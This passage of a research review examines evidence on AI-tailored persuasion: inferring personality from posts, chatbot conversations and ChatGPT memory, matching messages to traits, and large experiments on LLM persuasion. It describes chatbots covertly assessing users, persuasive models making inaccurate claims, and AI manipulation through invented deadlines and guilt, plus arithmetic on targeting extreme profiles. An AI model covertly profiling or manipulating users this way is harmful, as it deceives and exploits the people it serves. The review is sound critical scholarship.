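Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. Values overlap only partly with traits. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Laura Parks-Leduc, Gilad Feldman and Anat Bardi found that agreeableness correlated at about 0.6 with valuing benevolence, but neuroticism was almost unrelated to any value. The short questionnaire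 in the European Social Survey asks only two or three questions about each value, and the internal consistency of these sets of questions is often well below 0.7. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites evidence that Schwartz's model, like the Big Five, fits less well in poorer societies.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, concerns what people count as right and wrong. Its original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In American samples, liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. Jesse Graham and colleagues (2011) reported retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 over about five weeks, roughly as good as those for the Big Five. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality, because some people think fair shares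 are equal shares and others think shares should match what each person contributed.

Regulatory focus, a concept from Tory Higgins, describes what motivates a person. People with a promotion focus pursue hopes and gains, while people with a prevention focus attend to duties and safety. A gym could advertise more energy to the first group and a lower risk of heart disease to the second. But measuring a person's focus is difficult. Amy Summerville and Neal Roese (2008) compared two widely used questionnaires and found that their results were largely unrelated, so someone could be classed as promotion-focused on one but not the other. Experimenters can also shift people's focus temporarily by asking them to write about their hopes or obligations, so this may be another state that a persuader could create.

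## Inferring a profile from what a person writes

Companies rarely get people to fill in a personality questionnaire before trying to sell them something, so a system that tailors messages to traits has to estimate those traits from other evidence, such as posts, purchases or conversations. The argument's third premise is that an AI can do this.

### From Facebook Likes to trait scores

To build a trait predictor, researchers recruit people who fill in a questionnaire and share a record of their behaviour. They convert the record into numbers and fit a formula that predicts the questionnaire scores from those numbers. They then test the formula on people whose data they had set aside, because a formula with thousands of inputs can fit any group by coincidence. They usually report accuracy as the correlation between these people's predicted and questionnaire scores.

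In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted people's characteristics from the Likes of about 58,000 Facebook users. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,000 Likes. They compressed the columns into 100 components, which are combinations of Likes that tend to occur together, and used those to make the predictions. The correlations between predicted and measured personality traits ran from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness. The method requires no theory of why a Like is informative. For example, liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

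In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared such predictions with the judgments of people's Facebook friends. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, and the friends' judgments had a correlation of 0.49. The comparison somewhat favours the computer, because it was trained on thousands of other people's questionnaires to predict such scores, while the friends only answered ten questions about someone they knew.

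A 2018 meta-analysis by Danny Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni covered a wider range of social media data. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports its correlations as 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) also used social media data to predict income. Their predictions for 2,623 Americans, based on Likes and status updates, correlated with income at up to 0.43.

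### Language models as judges of character

All these formulas have to be trained on many completed questionnaires. A language model may not need them, because its training text already includes a great deal about personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 1,000 people from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, based on their last 200 Facebook status updates. The average correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, compared with 0.37 for an earlier system trained specifically for the task. The models achieved much of that accuracy with just 20 updates, or roughly 340 words.

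The models also made systematic mistakes about sex differences. In the questionnaires, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models rated women higher on agreeableness but not on neuroticism, and also rated them higher on the other three traits. But they ranked people within each sex about equally well, so a persuader who knew people's sex could correct for most of these errors.

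Interviews have given much less consistent results. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. When one model scored the same transcripts three times, its scores agreed closely (0.81 to 1.00, depending on the trait). But no model's trait scores correlated above 0.25 with the questionnaire scores, so they had little validity.

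Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, tried again with 518 of these interviews. Given only instructions, GPT-5 mini did no better than the earlier models, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.16. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on 80% of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. On the remaining interviews, the correlations across two training runs were 0.69 and 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 both times for agreeableness, and about 0.4 for neuroticism. They ranged from 0.17 to 0.39 for extraversion and were slightly below zero for openness.

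The figures for conscientiousness and agreeableness are the highest here, but they may be inflated. The interviews came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, students and other adults, and the questions differed between studies. A fine-tuned model could do well partly by recognising which study a transcript came from and predicting that group's average. In the same paper, a simpler method predicted no better when trained on 414 people than on 82, as one would expect if the useful signal were mainly these group differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an untuned setting may explain the lack of improvement instead. They also tested on only one random fifth of the sample, so the figures could be high partly by chance.

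People seem to reveal more when they speak freely than in interviews. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people who either said whatever came to mind or kept short video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as friends' ratings typically do, or better, and averaging the seven models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study had just over 160 participants and did not test the models against participants' own friends or relatives. The benchmark for friends' ratings comes from earlier research.

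*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports a similar result for symptoms of mental illness. Model ratings of short diaries correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 typical of ratings by people who know the person. This suggests that, with suitable text, a language model can assess a stranger roughly as well as an acquaintance can.

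### Does it help to ask questions?

A chatbot can steer the conversation to draw out text that is suitable for inferring a profile. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. They randomly assigned each user to a chatbot instructed to secretly assess the user's Big Five traits, to get to know the user, or just to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored each user from the transcript. The last column of the table applies the median-cut formula to the average correlation.

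| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits | Users on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess personality covertly | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 54% |

Asking the right questions nearly quadrupled the correlation. People found the chatbot's covert assessment as natural, pleasant and engaging as the friendly chat. Accuracy differed little by age, sex, race, education or income, though the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences.

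*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 using 20 short guided conversations per person. One question was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. With only 33 participants, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. Participants rated the accuracy of the chatbot's profile of them 4 out of 5, but this is weak evidence because Forer's students rated a generic text at least as highly.

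### Chat histories and memory

Most people use chatbots as assistants, which was the least revealing condition in that experiment, but they use them for months and often for private matters. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort users into three levels on each trait. The model beat the baseline in several cases, with a 44% improvement for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, as with random guessing among equal groups, the model was right about 48% of the time in those conversations.

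Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the model's best accuracy was 61%, and that it did better with longer histories but predicted conscientiousness poorly. The best result from many combinations of trait and topic tends to overstate how well a method works. Still, the study used ordinary conversations that weren't designed to reveal anything, so it probably comes closest to what a chatbot company could do with the data it already holds.

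There is a lot of such data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, with about 160 conversations each. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied histories from 1,057 users in the same countries. They found that ChatGPT logs were comparable to the same people's Google searches and YouTube viewing for profiling, even without names and other identifiers. The model tended to misjudge people who didn't fit its default assumptions. They tested demographic attributes rather than personality traits, but a model could easily misread character in the same way.

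Several chatbots now also save notes about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory about 65 users. The researchers found that only 4% followed a request to remember something, but they searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased in other ways. They classified 52% of the entries as psychological. One recorded that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions, and another that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save health information unless the user asks, yet it had saved some about 35% of the participants.

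Most entries were faithful to the conversation. An AI judge rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing what the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, a user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana."

Almost three quarters of the psychological entries were about desires (preferences, wishes and goals). These may be more useful to a persuader than trait scores. Someone selling career coaching would learn more from the entry about fear of failure than from a neuroticism percentile, and wouldn't need a theory of personality to use it.

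ChatGPT's memory has grown since those entries. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) describes a summary, with headings such as "Helpful User Insights", that ChatGPT compiles from a paying user's past conversations. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a more advanced memory system in January 2026, and that users can switch memory off.

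### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

Suppose the burglar alarm company emails 10,000 people. It has a general advert, a frightening version for people above the median in neuroticism, and a version about convenience for people below it. Compared with the general advert, the right version raises a person's chance of buying by x, and the wrong version lowers it by x.

If inferred and measured neuroticism correlate at 0.4, the company places about 63% of people on the correct side of the median. The average net gain per person is therefore:

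0.63x − 0.37x = 0.26x

If x is 2 percentage points, knowing everyone's neuroticism perfectly would add 200 sales, and using the inferred scores would add about 52. At 0.12, the average for the plain assistant, the inferred scores would add about 15.

A wrong match can lose more sales than a right one gains. If it loses twice as many, targeting everybody would lose the company about 21 sales overall. The company could instead send the special versions only to the tenth of people with the highest inferred scores and the tenth with the lowest, and the general advert to everyone else. It would match about 77% of the people in those two groups correctly and gain about 13 sales. A persuader can therefore profit from inferences too noisy to use on everyone by targeting only the people with the most extreme scores.

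The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because most sorting errors involve people near the median, who probably respond much the same to either version. If the gain or loss grows in proportion to a person's distance from the median, a correlation of 0.4 yields 40% of the gain from perfect knowledge instead of 26%.

### Are questionnaires the right standard?

All these correlations use questionnaire scores as the measure of personality, but those scores are imperfect. Some of the error is random. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.4 implies a correlation of about 0.45 with an error-free score. The rest of the error is harder to correct because questionnaires record how people see themselves. Zhu and colleagues say their models predict self-reports, not personality itself, and Matšenas and colleagues call this kind of validation "inherently circular".

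A model's estimate could be right even when it differs from someone's questionnaire. Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of their users. On conscientiousness, the language models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. Perhaps the models and the friends both detected untidiness that the users preferred not to report, or their ratings reflected the same stereotype.

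A persuader needs the score to predict how a person will respond, whether or not it measures "true" neuroticism. But that makes the evidence on traits less impressive. Suppose inferred neuroticism correlates with measured neuroticism at 0.4, and measured neuroticism correlates with the response to a frightening advert at 0.3. If the inferred score predicts the response only through the trait, its correlation with the response is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which places about 54% of people on the correct side of the median. The third premise is therefore reasonably well supported for traits, which can be inferred about as accurately as an acquaintance would judge them, but much less well supported for what sways people.

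A system could predict a person's responses directly from everything they have written, without first estimating a personality trait. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. Its answers matched people's real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A model given only a person's age, sex, race and political ideology reached 71%, so the two-hour interviews added about 14 points. The questions concerned opinions people already held, which are probably easier to predict than their reactions to attempts to change those opinions.

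## Matching the message to the person

A profile helps a persuader only if it changes which message they should send. The argument's fourth premise is that a message fitted to the person beats the best general message. This can be true only if people differ in which message works best on them, not just in how easy they are to persuade.

Suppose a charity has two appeals. Appeal A raises support by 6 points among extraverts and 4 among introverts, while appeal B raises it by 5 and 3. Extraverts are easier to persuade, but A works better on both groups, so the charity can ignore its profiles and send A to everyone. Now suppose that B instead raises support by 4 points among extraverts and 6 among introverts. If the groups are the same size, either appeal gains an average of 5 points when everyone gets it, and sending each group its better appeal gains 6. In general:

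gain from matching = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

Matching the message to the person has no benefit when one message works best on everybody. Errors in the profiles also reduce the benefit, as they did for the burglar alarm company.

### Why a match might persuade

Jacob Teeny, Joseph Siev, Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty reviewed the theories of matching in 2021. The simplest explanation for why matching works is that the message is more relevant to the person. A nervous driver, for example, learns more from a car advert about airbags than from one about acceleration. A matched message may also be easier to process, and people tend to mistake that ease for truth or quality, as they do with repeated statements.

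A match can also make people pay closer attention, which helps only if the arguments are good. In experiments by Christian Wheeler, Petty and George Bizer (2005), adverts styled to suit the reader's personality were more persuasive than mismatched ones when their arguments were strong, and less persuasive when they were weak. Finally, people may trust a source that seems to understand them. They might stop trusting one that seems to know too much, but in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted adverts.

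Which explanation is right matters for the fifth premise, because relevance and attention help people reason, while ease of processing can mislead them. Most experiments on matching measure only whether the matching worked.

### Adverts for extraverts

*Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012) tested five adverts for one product, each aimed at a different Big Five trait. The 324 people who rated them tended to prefer the adverts that suited their own personality. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports the average effect in those tests as a correlation of 0.17. If half the participants get the matched message, that is a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a random person who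 got the matched message would be more persuaded than a random person who got the comparison message about 60% of the time. This supports the fourth premise only to the extent that the comparison messages were strong general ones.

The best-known field evidence comes from Facebook. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski, Gideon Nave and David Stillwell (2017) ran three advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages that extraverts or introverts tend to like. A beauty retailer's advert for introverts, for example, carried the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matched adverts drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. However, the beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases.

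Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not true experiments. Facebook's software selects who within an audience sees an advert, favouring users it predicts will respond. The extraverts who saw the matched advert may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched one. Matz and her colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The software may not explain the whole effect, but without random assignment nobody can tell how much of the 40% or 50% came from matching.

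### Better than the wrong message

Several experiments with AI compare well-matched messages with badly matched ones. Simchon and colleagues took ten political adverts that had run on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how strongly each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated each advert's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and filled in an openness questionnaire. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between person and advert. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness. The effect was smaller for these versions, at 0.01 (not statistically significant) and 0.03.

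Simchon and colleagues accept that these effects are small but argue that they add up. They calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But "persuaded" here means rating the advert above the midpoint of the scale, a much weaker effect than changing a vote. The studies also didn't include an advert written to appeal to everyone, so they can't test the fourth premise.

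Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone adverts aimed at people high in openness or in neuroticism, and tested them alongside human-written adverts on 400 people. Among those who saw the AI's openness advert, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for the others. The neuroticism advert did worse with its intended audience (3.77 against 4.15), though that difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that anxious people avoid messages that touch on their anxieties. If so, trying to frighten them into buying may not work.

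These figures could have a simpler explanation, because they compare different kinds of people reading the same advert. The same pattern would appear without any matching if open people like new phones and anxious people are wary of spending money. A second experiment, with 800 people, used newer models and adverts based on general principles such as authority and scarcity. Participants preferred the AI's adverts to human-written ones 59% of the time, but the adverts were not tailored to them.

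In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each message, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Participants in China then said which version they found more persuasive. In the first study, with 189 people, the expected preference for the matching version appeared only for vaccination messages tailored to conscientiousness. One likely reason is that tailoring had changed the content. The smartwatch advert for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the advert for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and gave little information about its functions.

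In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 which product features both versions had to mention. Most of the expected preferences then appeared, with effect sizes (d) between 0.32 and 0.45. In a third study with more topics and traits, 16 of 18 tests were significant. This suggests that a language model can match style to personality, but may weaken the argument when it does so unless someone specifies the content first.

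Xu and colleagues also found that some versions appealed to people regardless of their personality. They call this a topic stereotype, meaning that people expect a music festival to sound exciting and a disaster appeal to sound kind. Participants as a whole preferred the extraverted version of the festival advert by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, depending on the question. The largest gap between high and low scorers on any trait in that study was 0.68. Even if the more and less extraverted halves had differed by that much, the less extraverted half would still have preferred the extraverted version by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. As with the charity whose appeal A worked better on both groups, an organiser who sent introverts the "matched" advert would therefore have done worse than one who sent everyone the extraverted version.

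### Against a general message

Microtargeting means tailoring political messages to individuals or small groups. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made the comparison needed to test the fourth premise. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had just written using up to nine of those facts. The second read a GPT-4 message written for someone with different attributes, and the third read a general GPT-4 message written to be as persuasive as possible without personal data. The control group read nothing. The table shows how far each kind of message moved support, in percentage points compared with the control group.

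| Issue | Matched | General | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The NATO results show why studies of matching should also test a general message. The matched message was nearly six times as effective as the mismatched one, but the general message was more effective than both. On average across the issues, the matched messages did not differ significantly from the mismatched or general ones. Adding more personal facts made no clear difference (0.13 points per fact, which could be due to chance).

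Matching may have failed because there were few differences between audiences to exploit. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck concluded from 59 experiments that political adverts have small effects that vary little between audiences. GPT-4 may also have written for crude stereotypes of groups such as religious Democratic women in their fifties. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues did find that microtargeting had an advantage on some issues, after first measuring how different groups reacted to a set of messages. GPT-4 had no such measurements to work from.

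Teeny and Matz responded that GPT-4 had not personalised its messages enough, and that they would expect a null result when messages were tailored to simple demographic facts rather than rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that a different method might work. But they find the second point puzzling, since party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the data real campaigns have. They also point out that they measured changes in attitude, which several of the opposing studies did not.

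Teeny and Matz's experiments with other colleagues, published the same year, used ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 to match messages to personality, moral foundations and other characteristics. Of 33 tests, 20 were significant. Extraversion and openness gave the most consistent results, and agreeableness never gave a significant one. Most of the tests compared matched messages with each other, but the last experiment included a general message. For each of 297 people, ChatGPT wrote an advert based on whichever of three traits was furthest from average. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised advert first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw a general advert first, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant.

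This is the best evidence that psychological matching can beat a general message, but the general message was weak. The researchers asked ChatGPT for "a short ad" for the product five times and showed each participant one at random. An advertiser would test the ads and keep the best. The traits also came from questionnaires participants had filled in months earlier, and their scores had hardly changed since. A company that inferred traits would have much noisier profiles.

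In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Participants could donate any part of a real ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the others. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were falsely tailored, meaning they were written for someone with a different profile. For example, a conservative older man might get a post aimed at young left-wing women.

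In the first study (658 people), tailored posts raised no more money than general ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less than tailored ones. In the second (642 people), tailored posts attracted 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain over a general post is about a quarter of a cent, and some of it probably came out of the other posts' shares, since all six competed for the same ten cents. The AI-written posts were the same in both studies, so the second study's gain may be due to chance or to the human writers, who this time wrote for people like themselves.

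In the second study, people rated AI-written posts on a seven-point scale. General posts averaged 4.94, posts tailored to the reader's profile 4.93, and posts tailored to a wrong profile 4.55. A correct profile therefore helped only in comparison with a wrong one, and a general message did about as well without any profile.

### What the 81.2% compares

The most quoted figure on the power of AI tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In online debates lasting about ten minutes, 900 Americans argued against either GPT-4 or another participant about questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some of the human and AI opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before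 and after the debate. The table shows the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's side, compared with debates against a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% therefore reflects two changes at once: GPT-4 replaced a human, and it had personal data. To isolate the effect of the data, we can divide the odds ratio for GPT-4 with data by the one for GPT-4 without it:

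1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487, an increase of 48.7%

The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 would be more persuasive with the data than without it about 60% of the time (1.487 ÷ 2.487), with an interval of 49% to 69%.

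Later papers often get this wrong. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the result as an "81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization", which confuses odds with probability and attributes the whole difference between GPT-4 and a human to personalisation. They then converted the figure to a d of 0.33 to decide how many participants they needed. The same formula turns 48.7% into a d of 0.22, which takes more than twice as many people to detect. In their own experiment, texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did (d = −0.01). Meguellati and colleagues make a smaller mistake when they write that GPT-4 with personal data won about two-thirds of trials. The actual figure is 64.4%, and it excludes trials in which the two opponents were equally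 persuasive.

Pooled studies can't yet show how much personalisation adds to AI persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders, but only the experiment by Salvi's team used personalisation. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was almost exactly zero (0.02 standard deviations), and results varied widely between studies. The type of model, the topic and the format together explained 82% of that variation, but the analysis fitted five terms for these factors to only 12 estimates and could easily have fitted noise.

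### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the average condition moved people 9.4 points. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

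The size of the study let the researchers compare several ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
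| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing the best reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each candidate reply would change the person's mind, and used its predictions to choose the best reply. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o.

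The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the second, they further trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, the model that chose between replies had all of this information. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than 1 point in any study. With so many participants, there is little doubt that tailoring had a small positive effect.

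The researchers also compared rhetorical strategies by randomly varying the instructions on how to argue. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. The next best strategy gained 1.37 points over the basic instruction. Moral reframing (arguing in terms of the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences and feelings before arguing) both depend on understanding the listener, and both did worse than the basic instruction. The models apparently did better by increasing their claim density than by using more psychological approaches.

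The newer GPT-4o was less accurate when its instructions emphasised facts (62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise). When the researchers combined all the most effective settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The most persuasive setup could therefore still harm people's reasoning by filling the conversation with plausible errors that would convince almost anyone.

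Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tailoring in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Nearly all of their AI messages and conversations shifted attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 points, but the researchers found no evidence that microtargeting beat a single general message. They found no advantage for conversation either, whereas Hackenburg's team found a large one. Hackenburg's study was far bigger and its conversations were much more persuasive, so its estimate is probably the better guide to what current systems can do.

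### Adapting to the body

A system could also tailor its messages to a person's passing state instead of a lasting trait. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors on 24 people. Each person had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone.

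In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (3.75 against 2.33). Across all conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position. Participants moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

These are large effects for so little information, but the experiment doesn't show that the readings caused them, because the chatbot without the readings also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which alone could have made it seem more persuasive. In an earlier check, judges saw clear signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both the readings and the instruction, in 15% when it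 had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the readings. So the readings did change what it wrote. Researchers could test whether they also helped the chatbot infer the person's state by giving it somebody else's heart rate and seeing whether it persuaded people just as well.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies measure. People can rate a message as persuasive because it is well written or seems meant for someone like them, without changing their minds. When Teeny, Matz and their colleagues showed each person only one version of an advert or speech, matching raised its ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate. Simchon and his colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions.

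That correlation allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of study. Suppose matching raises ratings by 0.2 standard deviations over a general message, which is typical of the Rome adverts when the same people rated both. If 0.41 of that gain carries over to attitudes, they should shift by about 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. If the persuader has to infer the trait, and the inference correlates with the true score at 0.4, about 0.8 points remain. This is a generous estimate, because it assumes that whatever raises a rating also changes the attitude. Even so, it is not far from the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, so the optimistic and pessimistic studies may be measuring much the same small effect.

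Much of the remaining variation in results depends on what tailored messages are compared with. They usually beat mismatched messages, sometimes beat an average general message, and have not clearly beaten a general message written to be as persuasive as possible. Even the general messages in the political experiments were first drafts that nobody had tested against alternatives, so a determined persuader could write stronger ones.

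It is still unclear whether psychological profiles would work better than demographic ones. The large political experiments didn't use personality traits, and the personality experiments were small and mostly measured ratings. But the models in Hackenburg's study had each person's own explanation of their view. That seems more useful for changing the view than an extraversion score, yet it gained them less than a point.

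Conversation makes the value of a profile harder to measure, because a chatbot without one still reads what the person types and can answer their objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information adds to a system that is already adapting, and the total benefit of adapting could be much larger. Comparing a conversation with a single message doesn't isolate that benefit either, because a conversation also has room for many more arguments.

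Nearly all of these experiments used models released between 2020 and early 2025. Current models may be better at tailoring messages to a particular person, but they are probably also better at writing messages that persuade people in general, so the advantage of tailoring could grow or shrink. None of the studies described here met all the requirements of a convincing test, which would randomly assign people to either a trait-matched message or the most persuasive of several general messages, then measure what they believe or buy weeks later.

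The fourth premise is weak on current evidence. Tailoring can help, but it adds 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4, which is about as much as a persuader would gain by talking to 5% more people.

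## Bias-based techniques in live conversation with AI

A chatbot can exploit a weakness that nearly everyone shares without having a profile of the user. For example, it could invent a deadline, ask for a small commitment before a large one, or make the user feel guilty. To find out whether such techniques make a chatbot more persuasive, researchers have to compare a chatbot that uses them with one that has the same goal but no particular method. A comparison with people who had no persuasive conversation measures only the effect of the whole conversation, to which the techniques may have contributed little.

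### A hidden goal, with and without techniques

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be cheap but require an expensive subscription, and a harmful response to the conflict might be to take all the blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

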